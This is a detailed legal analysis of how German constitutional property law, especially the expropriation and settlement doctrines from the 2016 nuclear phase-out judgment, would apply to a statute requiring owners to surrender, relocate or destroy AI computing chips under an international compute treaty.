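The second part of the test had been uncertain for decades. In its full German judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court admitted that its own decisions conflicted. It had expressly said in its 1968 ruling on the Hamburg dikes, and again in decisions from 1977 and 1991, that an expropriation did not require an acquisition.

In 2001 the court changed its position and limited expropriation to cases in which the state obtains goods for a specific project that serves a public task. The case concerned the reallocation of building land, in which an authority pools awkwardly shaped plots and redistributes them so that owners can build on them. The court relied on this limit again in 2010, in a case about heirs who could not be traced, but left the question open in its 2013 judgment on the Garzweiler mine. The nuclear companies therefore had reason to hope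 for a broader definition.

Neither the wording of Article 14 nor its history settled whether an expropriation requires an acquisition of property. The text does not mention this requirement, but does not exclude it either. Towards the end of the German Empire, lawyers understood expropriation as the transfer of a particular object by an individual decision. Under the Weimar constitution, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, extended the concept to statutes that merely restricted existing rights.

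The court thought it likely, though far from clear, that the drafters of the Basic Law meant to adopt this broader concept along with the Weimar wording. Hermann von Mangoldt, chairman of the committee on basic principles, had referred there to a leading Weimar commentary in which expropriation did not require a transfer. The court gave this little weight because the committee never discussed the point in detail. Fehling and Overkamp mention further evidence from the legal scholar Jörg Berkemann that the same committee regarded the reallocation of building land as expropriation, although the state acquires nothing by it. The history therefore weighs somewhat against the court's definition.

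The court rested its decision mainly on how the property guarantee works today. Constitutional property now includes shares, copyrights, patents, pension entitlements and even a tenant's possession of a flat. Parliament has to adjust all these rights to one another and to the public interest, and Article 14(1) gives it the room it needs to do so. Article 14(3), by contrast, imposes fixed conditions and always requires compensation. If every statute that ended an existing right were an expropriation, ordinary reforms of patent or pension law would have to satisfy the linking clause. The court therefore kept to the narrow, classic definition of expropriation.

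The court's next argument concerned property that the state takes without wanting it, mostly things that are tainted or that the public regards as a burden. Its examples were property that offenders obtained through crime, dogs of certain breeds whose import and transport parliament had banned, and objects that investigators seize as evidence. The state does not normally pay in such cases, which the court found consistent with the social duty of property.

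The requirement also makes it clearer what counts as an expropriation. Nobody disputes that the police may destroy seized drugs without paying the dealer. If taking an object away were enough for an expropriation, Article 14(3) would seem to require compensation for the drugs.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. A court could make an exception for drugs and stolen goods and still treat the destruction of lawful, harmless property as an expropriation. The examples show only that the state should not always have to pay when it takes something it does not want, not that the linking clause should never apply. The argument about parliament's room to reform property is more convincing, because a court would struggle to confine a broad concept of expropriation to the most serious cases without returning to the old dispute about severity.

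### The objections

Critics of the acquisition requirement often point out that the owner loses the property whether the state keeps it, gives it to someone else or throws it away. The court accepted this but replied that the Basic Law does not treat expropriation only from the owner's point of view. Article 14(3) also governs what the state may do when it wants private property for public tasks. It therefore matters whether the state removes something because it is socially harmful or because the state wants to use it.

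The reply explains why the state needs special authority to acquire private property, but it fits less well with the warning function that Weyreuther found in the linking clause. A parliament that orders the destruction of chips worth $31 million imposes the same loss on their owners as one that acquires them, and the public does not receive the chips. If the clause is meant to make members of parliament notice the cost, they need the warning at least as much when they order destruction.

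Other critics argued that an individual owner can bear a special sacrifice for the community even when no property is transferred. The court agreed, but said that such a sacrifice does not make a measure an expropriation.

They also feared that the narrow concept would leave owners unprotected. The court pointed out that a determination of content and limits must still be proportionate, treat owners equally and respect their legitimate expectations, and that it may require a settlement. Fehling and Overkamp think this has expanded the duty to provide settlements. Where the property is not tainted, they write, such a heavy loss will usually be proportionate only if the owner is paid. The owner may therefore receive a payment even without an expropriation, but parliament then does not have to satisfy the strict conditions of Article 14(3).

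Ludwigs had raised a more basic objection two years before the judgment. He was troubled by the requirement of an acquisition, but even more by the exclusion of indirect or de facto expropriation. He used that term for a restriction so intense that it permanently destroys the property's whole value and leaves the owner with a "formal shell". A fall in value alone would not be enough. The scholars he surveyed disagreed about whether the nuclear phase-out was an expropriation, on this ground or another, but more of them regarded it as a determination of content and limits.

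The European Court of Human Rights does recognise de facto expropriation, and considers a measure's real effect, not just its form. Fehling and Overkamp report that another scholar, Foroud Shirvani, criticised the German judges for not taking that court's case law into account when they defined expropriation. The dispute continues. Beham (2026), in *Indirekte Enteignung* ("Indirect expropriation"), a book on the duty to compensate under German, European and international law, describes the German doctrine as a "labyrinth" and devotes a separate section to "expropriation without acquisition of goods".

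There is also a technical doubt about how firmly the 2016 judgment settled the acquisition requirement. The court had already found that the companies lost no separate property right, so it could have rejected the expropriation claim without discussing acquisition. Berkemann made this point, and Fehling and Overkamp agree that the case did not really depend on the requirement. A future court might therefore find it easier to reconsider. But the judges discussed the requirement at length, put it in their headnotes and used it as an additional reason for the result, so a drafter should treat it as the law.

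### Six designs for a surrender act

A surrender act could deal with covered chips in six main ways. No German court has ruled on any of them, so the classifications in the table are predictions based on the 2016 test.

| What the act does | Does ownership change hands? | Does anyone acquire the chips? | Expropriation? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Federation takes title and uses the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very sure |
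| An international body takes title | Yes | Yes, if it needs the chips for its own tasks | Probably | Fairly sure |
| The Federation takes title only to destroy the chips | Yes, briefly | Disputed | Probably not | Unsure |
| The owner must destroy the chips | No; ownership ends with the chip | No | No | Sure |
| The chips move, but the owner keeps title and remote access | No | Not normally | No | Fairly sure |
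| The chips stay in place under monitoring | No | No | No | Very sure |

**Use by the Federation.** Suppose the act transfers every covered cluster to the Federation, which installs the chips in a public computing centre for supervised research. The Federation acquires specific property from its owners and uses it for a public task. This is a classic expropriation, so the linking clause applies.

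A government that wanted to avoid this result might cite a 1981 case in which the Constitutional Court considered a duty on publishers to give a public library a free copy of each work they printed. The library gained property, but the court treated the duty as a determination of content and limits because it was a general levy in kind and attached to each edition as soon as the edition came into existence. The government could try to describe the surrender of chips as a similar levy on everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

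The comparison with the book case fails for chips that companies already own, since no such duty existed when they bought them. It is a little stronger for chips bought after the act comes into force, because the buyer would already know about the duty. But the publishers gave up one copy and sold the rest, while the chip owner would have to deliver the whole cluster to the state, so a drafter would be unwise to rely on that case even for future purchases.

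A transfer to an international agency that Germany and other states have created by treaty could presumably also be an expropriation, because the acquirer does not have to be the German state. The court's definition includes third parties who receive property in the public interest, and the expropriations in the Garzweiler case benefited a private lignite mining company.

The answer may depend on what the agency does with the chips. If it runs them for permitted research or uses them to test verification methods, it acquires goods in the court's sense. If it locks them in a warehouse so that nobody can use them, the case looks more like destruction. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by stating in the act what the agency needs the chips for. Under the treaty proposals, a withdrawing state may also have to send its clusters abroad into approved custody, which is a different case because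 the German owners would not necessarily lose title.

An act could order companies to shred their chips and prove it. The companies would lose their property completely, but no one would acquire it. The court expressly mentioned destruction among the measures that fall outside its definition of expropriation under Article 14(3), although its examples concerned goods that the authorities had seized under criminal or police law.

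The 2016 judgment leaves little doubt that the linking clause applies when the state takes chips and uses them, but not when it orders their owner to destroy them. A finance ministry might prefer destruction for this reason, but it might not save money. The court applies stricter requirements of proportionality when the state removes specific property without acquiring it, and parliament must always ask whether a settlement is necessary.

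**Relocation.** Scher and colleagues propose moving small clusters into shared facilities and letting their owners use them remotely. The owner keeps title, and the facility gains physical control. Constitutional property includes possession, so the move is certainly an interference. But the facility holds the chips on the owner's behalf and under public supervision. The court's example of evidence is a helpful comparison, because investigators take an object from its owner, sometimes for years, without expropriating anyone.

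The answer could change depending on what the facility may do with the chips. If it may sell idle computing time on its own account, it gains a right to use other people's chips, and this might be a partial expropriation for its benefit. The same risk arises if the facility mixes all the chips together, because each former owner would then have exchanged specific chips for a contractual right to an equivalent amount of computing time.

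The 2001 decision on building land gives the government some support for such an exchange. Those owners also gave up particular plots and received others in return, and the court did not regard this as expropriation. However, the reallocation mainly balanced the interests of neighbouring landowners, whereas pooling chips would serve an international security policy. It would be safer to record who owns which chips and to prohibit the facility from using them for its own purposes.

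Relocation also affects the company that owns the shared facility. If the act obliges a private data centre to house other people's chips, it gives those people, or the state, the use of part of the building. A lasting right to occupy that space could be a partial expropriation of the data centre, even though the act does not expropriate the chip owners.

If a large data centre stays where it is while inspectors check its workloads and the operator installs security equipment, this is a restriction on use. That remains true if the act bans large training runs, and even if the authority orders the operator to switch off the chips permanently because it cannot verify what they are doing. The nuclear companies were in much the same position, because they still owned their power stations but could no longer run them.

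Ludwigs's criticism is strongest when the shutdown is permanent. The owner would be left with idle hardware and bills for the building, and would probably say this amounts to expropriation. Under the German test it does not, so the owner could not rely on the linking clause to object to the lack of a compensation rule, and would have to argue that the order is disproportionate.

### When the state takes title in order to destroy the chips

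The hardest case is a law that transfers ownership of the chips to the Federation solely so that it can destroy them. A government might choose this design because officials could count the chips at a central site, keep them away from smugglers and show foreign inspectors that they had been destroyed. It also would not have to trust hundreds of companies to destroy the chips properly themselves.

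The case for expropriation starts with the court's own definition, because the state deprives the owner of the chips and obtains them for itself. Title passes to the state, which would not happen under an order to destroy one's own property. When the court explained why taking property without acquiring it should fall outside Article 14(3), it described situations in which ownership does not pass to the state or a third party. A test based only on title would also give the clear dividing line that the court wanted.

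Chips are also hard to class as tainted goods. Their owners bought them lawfully and may have used them for weather forecasts or drug research. Under the treaty proposals, someone with an isolated group of ten H100s could keep them, while a company with forty would lose identical hardware. The supposed danger comes from large clusters and what people do with them, so it is harder to call an individual chip a burden on the public than to call heroin or a dangerous dog one.

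The transfer also gives the state the control it needs to destroy the chips. Destroying them might fulfil Germany's own obligation under the treaty, and one could call that a public task for which the state acquires goods.

However, in requiring acquisition, the court looked beyond title and asked whether the state has its own interest in obtaining the object for the public good. In answering the critics, it contrasted property that the state removes as socially harmful with property that it transfers to use for its tasks. A government that sends chips straight to a shredder does not use them in any ordinary sense, because its aim is to destroy them.

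Criminal law provides a further argument against treating the surrender of chips as an expropriation. When a German court orders the confiscation of an object, section 75 of the Criminal Code transfers title to the state once the order is final, and the state may then keep or sell the object. The Constitutional Court nevertheless used property obtained through crime as an example of a taking without a transfer to the state. That description was not quite accurate, but the example suggests that a transfer of title is not enough to make a taking an expropriation.

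The dog example helps answer the objection that chip owners have done nothing wrong. A person may have bought a dog long before parliament declared the breed dangerous, but the court still thought it appropriate to treat measures against such dogs as determinations of content and limits. An owner's lack of fault matters to whether a measure is proportionate, but it does not increase the state's interest in acquiring the object.

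Consistency is also a problem, because an order to destroy the chips at the company's premises has almost the same effect as a transfer to the Federation for destruction the next morning. If only the transfer counted as expropriation, the constitutional rules would depend on who held title just before the chips were destroyed.

The arguments against treating the surrender as an expropriation are probably stronger, provided that the act requires prompt destruction of the chips and allows no other use. The court's reasons concern the purpose of the taking, and here the purpose is to remove the chips from circulation. But the plain wording of the definition supports the contrary view, and a court uneasy about destroying lawful property could adopt that view without abandoning the 2016 test.

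Small changes to the act could turn the surrender into an expropriation. The Federation would acquire a useful asset if the act let it keep the chips in reserve until negotiations with other countries had finished, run them for a few months, or reuse the memory and sell the remaining parts for revenue. Such options look attractive when hardware is scarce, and a ministry might add them late in the drafting without noticing their constitutional effect.

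### Why a cautious drafter should write the compensation rule anyway

Wrongly leaving out compensation is a more serious mistake than including it unnecessarily. If the drafter leaves it out because they decide that a transfer for destruction is not an expropriation, and the Constitutional Court disagrees, the court strikes down the power to take the chips, perhaps after some have already been scrapped. If the drafter includes a proper compensation rule and the court finds no expropriation, the rule does no constitutional harm, because Parliament may pay owners more than the Basic Law requires. The payment can also serve as the settlement that the act might have needed anyway to be proportionate.

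The rule must name the event that triggers payment. It could state that an owner receives compensation for every chip whose title passes to the Federation under a particular section. An owner can apply this rule without knowing how constitutional lawyers classify the transfer. A catch-all clause would leave that classification to the courts.

This precaution makes sense for transfers of title to the Federation or to an international body. It is unnecessary for on-site monitoring, and for relocation where owners keep full title and remote access, because these are fairly clearly not expropriations. A drafter should still check whether owners in those cases need some relief, but has more freedom in choosing what kind.

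The most obvious drawback is expense. Taking a university's 24 H100s would give it a claim starting from their purchase value, about $750,000 at mid-2025 prices. If the law had only needed to provide a settlement, parliament might have been able to offer part of that sum, a longer transition or an exemption for research. Parliament gives up some of this flexibility by satisfying the linking clause.

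If the Federation pays for chips that it takes and destroys, it may also have to pay companies that must destroy identical chips themselves. These companies would have a respectable argument under Article 3 of the Basic Law, which requires equal treatment. A government that would pay for surrendered chips should therefore expect to pay, perhaps almost as much, if it instead orders owners to destroy them.

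Article 14(3) sets other conditions besides compensation. In its 2013 judgment on the Garzweiler mine, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the public purpose must be weighty enough to justify expropriation, and that the property must be indispensable for the project it is meant to serve. An act that provides for payment but does not meet these conditions would still be unconstitutional if the court classified the transfer as an expropriation.

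Indispensability could be hard to show for an act under which the Federation keeps and uses the chips. Both treaty texts allow large data centres to remain in private hands under supervision. A company could cite them as evidence that Germany can prevent dangerous training runs without owning any chips. The drafter would have to show why monitoring is not enough for the clusters in question, or identify a public project that needs them. Saving money on hardware for a government computing centre would be a poor reason, particularly if the government could buy the same chips on the market.

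## When the state must pay although nothing is expropriated

Under the 2016 test, an order to destroy lawfully bought chips is not an expropriation, so the linking clause does not apply to it. But the owner still loses the chips, and under Article 14(1) a law that determines the content and limits of property must be proportionate. Sometimes parliament can make such a law proportionate only by giving owners a settlement (Ausgleich), which may be money or some other relief.

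How far parliament may restrict owners depends partly on what they own. In its nuclear judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) said that protection is strongest for property that secures a person's own freedom, and that parliament may regulate property more heavily the greater its social function. A family home would be near the most protected end of this scale. The court put nuclear power stations near the other end, because they supplied the population with electricity and carried extreme risks. A large corporate AI cluster probably belongs closer to the power station than to the home.

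When a law takes away specific property and nobody acquires it, the stricter review always includes whether the state owes the owner a settlement, though it may owe nothing. That depends particularly on how far the owner is responsible for the reasons behind the law. The court referred here to its 2000 decision on contaminated land, in which it used the land's value after the clean-up as a rough ceiling on what a blameless owner must spend on removing the pollution.

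### Exemptions before money

A settlement can make a law constitutional only if the public interest justifies the interference in principle and the remaining problem is the burden on particular owners. If Germany could prevent dangerous training runs just as well by monitoring a cluster, an order to destroy it would be unnecessary, and paying the owner would not make the order lawful.

Even where a financial settlement would help, it is a last resort, because the property guarantee protects the property in the owner's hands before it protects its value. Parliament must therefore first try to write a law that does not overburden anyone, for instance through exemptions or a transition period. The court regards a restriction that needs a financial settlement as an exceptional case. A surrender act might let a hospital keep a cluster slightly above the threshold under supervision, or give a company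 time to finish its work, before anyone calculates a payment.

Owners do not have to accept a disproportionate law, so they must challenge it rather than let it stand and claim payment. In 2016 the court thus extended the principle of the gravel-pit ruling to excessive restrictions.

Suppose a company is ordered to destroy its 40 H100s and believes that inspections would have been enough. If it destroys the chips and then sues for the $1.2 million they were worth at mid-2025 prices, it will probably lose unless the act itself gives it a claim. It has about a month to decide whether to contest the order, and that decision may well depend on whether it can expect compensation, so a vague promise of a settlement is little help. The Constitutional Court dealt with this problem in a 1999 case about a villa, building on an earlier case about books.

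### The deposit copy

German states require publishers to give public libraries free copies of what they print. In 1954 a working group concluded that only the Constitutional Court could settle whether this was compatible with Article 14. The court ruled in 1981, after a publisher of expensive books in very small editions objected to the rule in Hesse, where the press law let the ministry demand free copies without exception.

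In *BVerfGE 58, 137* (1981), the court had no objection to the duty itself. A published book becomes part of the country's intellectual life, so the public has a good reason to want a copy preserved. For an ordinary print run, one copy costs the publisher almost nothing. The burden grows as the edition shrinks. One copy is 0.02 percent of an edition of 5,000 but 2 percent of an edition of 50, where each copy may also have cost far more to make.

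The court thought it unreasonable to demand the largest sacrifice from the publishers who took the greatest commercial risk, often for books that would not otherwise appear. It also objected that the rule treated publishers alike although their burdens were very unequal. The Hessian law was therefore unconstitutional to the extent that it ruled out reimbursement even for costly books in small editions.

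German lawyers trace the settlement doctrine to this ruling, and law students still practise on it. *Alte Meister als Pflichtexemplar* ("Old masters as deposit copies"), an exercise from TU Dresden, sets the problem in Saxony. Legislators have also learned from the ruling. According to the town of Gerlingen, publishers in Baden-Württemberg can ask the state library to cover their costs if free delivery would be unreasonable, for example because very few copies exist.

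A uniform duty to destroy chips could have the same fault as the Hessian rule. Losing one German cluster might hardly affect a global cloud provider, but a small research company might lose its only cluster.

### The villa nobody could use

Rhineland-Palatinate's monument protection law allowed an owner to demolish a protected building only if other public interests outweighed the interest in preserving it. The owner's own interests did not count. According to Quimbee's *Monument Protection Act Case*, a summary for law students, an industrial firm wanted to demolish a nineteenth-century villa on its property and the authorities refused permission. The firm had no sensible use for the building but still had to maintain it.

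The higher administrative court in Koblenz referred the law to the Constitutional Court, which decided on 2 March 1999 that the refusal was not an expropriation (*BVerfGE 100, 226*). A model answer in Universität Bonn's *Beispielsfall 1* confirms that the severity of the burden does not change this classification. Under the test that therefore applied, the legislature had to balance the owner's legitimate interests fairly against the public good, as the research service of the state's parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2000), noted.

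The court accepted that preserving monuments is an important task and that owners must tolerate a good deal for it, including the loss of a more profitable use. That duty ends when no sensible use remains. If an owner can neither use a building nor realistically sell it, but must still pay for its upkeep, ownership becomes a burden borne solely for the public. The monument law had no means of sparing such an owner, so the demolition rule was unconstitutional.

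The law did contain a catch-all clause, section 31(1), which provided for compensation if a measure had the effect of an expropriation in some other way. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this clause was inadequate and explained what a settlement rule must contain.

Parliament must set the conditions, type and extent of the settlement by statute. Officials and civil judges may not create one themselves, partly because the money comes from a budget that parliament controls. The statute must first provide for exemptions, transitional rules or other ways of avoiding the excessive burden. It may provide for a payment, or let the owner hand the property to the state at market value, only if those measures are impossible or would take a disproportionate effort.

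Finally, the statute must provide a procedure under which the authority that imposes the burden decides at the same time, at least in principle, whether the owner will receive a settlement. The company with 40 H100s would then know, when the destruction order arrived, whether it could expect payment, and could take that into account in deciding whether to challenge the order.

The catch-all clause met none of these requirements. It offered only money, left whoever applied it to work out when an effect was "expropriating", and provided no procedure for deciding on payment together with the refusal.

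The court in effect created a counterpart to the linking clause for heavy restrictions, although Article 14(1) contains no such wording. A law that orders chips destroyed therefore needs about as much drafting as one that transfers them to the state. It may even need more detail, because it must provide ways to avoid the loss before offering financial compensation.

It is less clear how precise the provision must be. When Rhineland-Palatinate drafted a corrected law, one critic complained that a single section combined several undefined terms, including "appropriate settlement". Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers buildings as different as castles and cottages. Chips are standard goods with model numbers and market prices, so a drafter would have less reason to be vague.

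### What was missing from the nuclear phase-out

In 2016 the court applied this doctrine to the nuclear phase-out. It found that the 2011 act lacked a settlement for some of the electricity volumes allocated in 2002 and for investments companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes.

After parliament fixed closing dates in 2011, E.ON and EnBW could still use all of their 2002 volumes and had capacity to spare. Vattenfall would be left with about 46,000 gigawatt-hours that it could not produce in its own stations, equivalent to about four and a half years' production at one power station. This was about 30% of its original allocation and 66% of what it still had at the end of 2010. RWE would be left with between 36,000 and 42,000 gigawatt-hours, or about four years' production at one station.

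The two companies could in theory have sold their unused volumes, but the only likely buyers were E.ON and EnBW, which could not have used all of the volumes and could largely dictate the price. The court did not consider this an entirely reasonable option.

The court gave the 2002 volumes special protection because Parliament had granted them, as part of a transitional arrangement, to make up for ending the companies' right to run their stations indefinitely. A legislature that makes such a promise may not withdraw it early just because it now takes a different view of the risks. It may do so only if keeping the promise would threaten serious harm to important public interests.

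The harm in this case would have been small. The lost production was about eight and a half years of one station's output, compared with the roughly 262 years' worth the industry had received in 2002. The act also put RWE and Vattenfall at a disadvantage to their competitors without good reason. The Krümmel station, which Vattenfall half owned, had to close after 27.36 years and was the only one to fall well short of the 32 years parliament had taken as its standard.

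Parliament could cancel the volumes granted in 2010 without paying anything, even though they came to more than 1,804 terawatt-hours, almost twice what then remained of the 2002 volumes. The companies owed the 2010 volumes to a new government's energy policy, not to their own investments or to anything they had given up in return. They also had little time to rely on them, since the extension appeared in the law gazette on 13 December 2010 and the government suspended it in practice the following March.

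The companies called the reversal irrational because, they said, Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German power stations. The court replied that parliament may respond to a change in the public's tolerance of a high-risk technology, even without new evidence of danger. But it warned that the wish to follow public opinion will often not, on its own, justify a sudden change that destroys protected investments.

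This is why the court treated the investments of 2010 and 2011 differently from the extension that had prompted them. The Bundestag voted for the extension on 28 October 2010, and the environment ministry announced the moratorium on 16 March 2011. Companies that upgraded their stations between those dates had relied on a decision by parliament and did not have to expect parliament to reverse it within the same term. RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 and spent nothing more on refitting it.

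The court protected this reliance only within quite narrow limits. Neither the coalition agreement of October 2009 nor the bill of September 2010 was enough, because investors who act before parliament has voted do so at their own risk. But within the period of less than five months, parliament remained responsible for the expectations it had created, even though closing the stations served a paramount public interest. The 2011 act therefore needed a rule for wasted investments, whatever sum each company could eventually prove.

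### A defective law that stayed in force

The court declared the provision setting the closing dates incompatible with the Basic Law because of these defects, but left it in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct it. Parliament could choose between several solutions, and the defects affected only marginal parts of a scheme whose main aim was lawful. Voiding the dates would have taken the law further from that aim.

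Because parliament wanted to end nuclear power anyway, the court did not hold it to the usual order of remedies. Parliament was free to extend the life of particular stations, ensure that companies could sell their electricity volumes on reasonable terms, or pay them. The payment had to be appropriate, but it did not have to match the full value of the lost electricity.

The consequences are much more serious when a statute breaches the linking clause, because the defective compensation rule also invalidates the power to take property. If the 2011 act had been an expropriation, its closing dates would have been invalid and the companies would have regained the right to produce electricity. Instead, their stations stayed shut while the government worked out how to compensate them.

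A small mistake about the settlement may not stop a programme that orders owners to destroy their chips, which could make destruction safer for the government than acquisition. But an act that ordered hundreds of companies to destroy chips within 120 days and offered no settlement would have a fundamental defect. The court would also have a strong reason to suspend the orders while it considered the case, because a shredded chip cannot be restored.

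### How parliament took ten years to pay

Parliament's first attempt at a repair was the Sixteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, dated 10 July 2018. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020), parliament's research service, the plan required companies to first make serious efforts to sell their unused volumes to competitors on appropriate terms. They could claim money from the state only if this failed, and they could not apply until 2023.

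The amendment would take effect once the European Commission approved the payments under EU state aid rules, or communicated "in a binding manner" that they needed no approval. The government never formally notified the Commission of the plan. On 4 July 2018 the Commission's competition department wrote that it thought a formal application unnecessary. The environment ministry treated this letter as the binding communication and announced that the amendment had come into force on 4 July, six days before the date on the act.

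Vattenfall took the matter to the EU's General Court, which found in July 2019 that the letter was only informal guidance. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in *16th AtG Amendment*, its order of 29 September 2020. The condition for the law's entry into force required a binding letter, but this one was expressly non-binding, and the ministry's announcement could not bring the law into force by itself. The whole amendment, including its rule on wasted investments, which the complaint had not challenged, had therefore never taken effect. More than two years after the deadline, the companies still had no settlement.

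The mistake was easy to avoid. The government had used the same wording in an earlier law on nuclear waste, but that time it notified the Commission and obtained a formal decision in June 2017. When it drafted the coal phase-out law in early 2020, it deliberately left out the word "binding".

Bringing the 2018 text into force unchanged would not have solved the problem either, because of its settlement rule. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the state may refuse to pay an owner who turns down a reasonable private sale, but the companies could not know in advance which terms they had to accept. They could sell too cheaply, or hold out for a better price and risk receiving nothing.

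The amendment also limited the claims to two-thirds of the volumes at Brunsbüttel and half of those at Krümmel, in line with Vattenfall's shares in the two stations. This could have reduced Vattenfall's claim twice, depending on how the rest of the provision worked. The court left the exact calculation open, because parliament should have written a clear rule instead of leaving the details to the companies. In *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* ("Avoidable and predictable", Verfassungsblog, 2020), Ludwigs recalled that the amendment had already drawn massive criticism at the committee hearing.

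The government then abandoned the general formula and negotiated with the companies. The resulting bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (18 March 2021), specifies a fixed sum for each company.

| Company | For wasted investments (€ million) | For unusable 2002 volumes (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | – | 1,425.4 | 1,425.4 |
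| RWE | 20.0 | 860.4 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 80.0 | – | 80.0 |
| PreussenElektra (E.ON) | 42.5 | – | 42.5 |
| All four | 142.5 | 2,285.8 | 2,428.3 |

RWE's payment for its unusable volumes comes to €33.22 per megawatt-hour. In return, the companies had to end all their lawsuits over the accelerated phase-out, including an international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, and agree not to bring new ones. The bill also dealt with state aid more sensibly than the 2018 amendment, because the state would pay first and reclaim the money with interest if the Commission or an EU court found the payments unlawful.

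Parliament passed the payments in the summer of 2021, ten years after the closing dates. Vattenfall, RWE and E.ON received €2.35 billion, roughly an eighth to a sixth of their estimated losses of €15 billion to €19 billion. EnBW received €80 million even though it could not have invoked the property guarantee in court.

The government preferred an agreement because it expected the companies to challenge any rule they had not accepted. Such an agreement is possible with four large utilities but not with several hundred chip owners, so a surrender act would need a general formula. The 2018 amendment shows mistakes to avoid in writing one.

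### Would owners of destroyed chips receive a settlement?

No court has decided whether owners must receive a settlement for lawful computer hardware that the state orders them to destroy. The answer would probably vary between owners, and their responsibility for the danger would be an important factor. Most companies with a covered cluster would never have trained a dangerous model. The risk would come from what others might do with similar hardware, so it is hard to blame a firm that uses 40 H100s to design drugs. An AI developer that had knowingly worked towards the most dangerous systems would have a weaker case. But even the nuclear companies, which ran a high-risk technology, obtained a settlement for part of their losses.

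Buying the chips lawfully does not guarantee an owner payment. Parliament may abolish lawfully acquired rights, but it can do so without any transition or replacement only in special circumstances. The date of purchase could matter more. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts that formally introducing a bill can undermine trust in the existing law. Someone who bought chips after the surrender bill reached the Bundestag would therefore have less reason to expect a settlement, and the act could set a cut-off date. A minister's speech or a report of treaty talks would probably be too vague to have this effect.

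Companies might also argue that the state encouraged them to invest. After the nuclear judgment, they would need to show more than a government strategy or a coalition agreement praising AI. Their argument would be much stronger if parliament had passed a law to promote AI data centres and then, in the same term, ordered the destruction of their chips. Public subsidies may not help the companies much. The court held that decades of state support for nuclear power did not remove the owners' protection, but that such support can give parliament more freedom to restrict the property.

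The length of the transition period could affect the cost more than anything else. Chips lose their commercial value much faster than power stations, so a company that could keep using its chips under supervision for a few years might recover most of what it paid. The transition period could then replace some or all of the payment. The 120 days in the treaty drafts would be too short for this. If the treaty did not allow a longer period, Germany would have to rely more on exemptions or payments.

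Destruction leaves the owner with no use at all. Chip owners would be worse off than the firm with the villa, which still had its building, or the nuclear companies, which kept their sites. The act could soften the loss by letting owners sell their chips to an approved facility before the deadline, and could even deny payment to those who refused a reasonable offer. But it would have to define a reasonable offer in advance and give owners a quick way to find out whether they had received one. If hundreds of companies had to sell to a few approved buyers within four months, those buyers could dictate the price, much as E.ON and EnBW could have done.

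The government would argue that preventing a catastrophe outweighs the owners' financial interests. That would help justify the destruction, but it would not determine who should bear the cost. In 2016 the court gave great weight to protecting life and health, but still required a settlement for companies that had relied on parliament's own decision.

A drug company would therefore have a strong claim to a settlement if it bought 40 H100s before anyone proposed the act and then had 120 days to destroy them. An AI developer might receive nothing if it bought the same chips after the bill was introduced and could use them for another two years.

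## Which chip owners can invoke the property guarantee

Under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, fundamental rights also apply to "domestic legal persons" as far as the nature of the right allows. Companies can own things, so they can hold the right to property. But the word "domestic" leaves out some foreign firms, and the Constitutional Court has excluded most bodies that belong to the German state. Some owners could therefore invoke the property guarantee against a surrender act, while others with identical chips could not.

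| Who owns the chips | Can the owner invoke Article 14? |
|---|---|
| Private company based in Germany | Yes |
| German subsidiary of a private US company | Yes |
| Private company based elsewhere in the EU | Yes |
| Private company based outside the EU | No, but international law may protect it |
| Public university or state research centre | No |
| Company in which German public bodies hold more than half | No |
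| Company based in Germany that another EU state owns | Yes, as an exception |
| Company that a state outside the EU controls | Probably not |

### Private companies, German and foreign

According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Eigentumsgarantie nach Art. 14 GG* (2006), the property guarantee protects individuals, limited companies, partnerships and private foundations. A company is domestic if it is actually run from Germany, and its private shareholders may come from anywhere. Amazon, for example, set up German companies to run its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg. One of these companies can invoke Article 14 if it owns the chips there, but a US company in the same group cannot if it has kept title. The name on the building does not show which company owns the chips, so officials would have to ask each operator for proof of ownership.

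In 2018, after prosecutors had searched the Munich office of the US law firm Jones Day, the Constitutional Court held that this dependent branch did not make the firm a domestic legal person. A US company that held chips in Frankfurt through a similar branch would probably be unable to invoke the property guarantee either. An American who owned the same chips personally could invoke it, because the guarantee covers individuals of any nationality.

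Companies based elsewhere in the EU, however, can invoke the guarantee, because the Constitutional Court extended Article 19(3) to them in 2011 (*BVerfGE 129, 78*) so that German law would not discriminate against them in breach of the EU treaties. The French cloud provider OVHcloud, which has a data centre in Limburg, could therefore invoke Article 14 for its chips there, whether the French company or a German subsidiary owns them.

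### Public universities and state-owned companies

German public bodies cannot invoke the property guarantee. The Federal Constitutional Court reasons that the state has to respect fundamental rights, so it cannot also claim them against itself. The court adds that a company or association deserves protection because of the people who act through it, and a public authority has no such people behind it. When one public body interferes with another's assets, the court sees a dispute about powers, which other constitutional rules resolve.

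The same applies to a private-law company if German public bodies own more than half of it. Otherwise a city could acquire fundamental rights by turning its waterworks into a limited company. This holds whether the body uses the property for a public task or rents it out like any landlord.

This rule would affect much of Germany's scientific computing. The supercomputing centre in Stuttgart belongs to the university, and the Leibniz centre in Garching belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, both public-law bodies. Forschungszentrum Jülich is a limited company, but its shareholders are the Federation and North Rhine-Westphalia. The host of a machine is not always its owner. An EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, procured Jülich's best-known machine, JUPITER.

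Public universities can invoke some fundamental rights, especially academic freedom, because that freedom is part of their purpose. A public university could argue that losing its chips would cripple its research, which might support an exemption but would not entitle it to compensation under Article 14(3). Only a private university could challenge the loss of its 24 H100s as a breach of its own property right.

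Some owners are harder to classify. Deutsche Telekom, which runs a large AI computing centre in Munich, is protected as long as public bodies remain minority shareholders. In 2025 the Federation and its development bank KfW together held a little over a quarter of the shares. The Max Planck Society can probably invoke the guarantee because it is a private association governed by its members, even though most of its money comes from the state.

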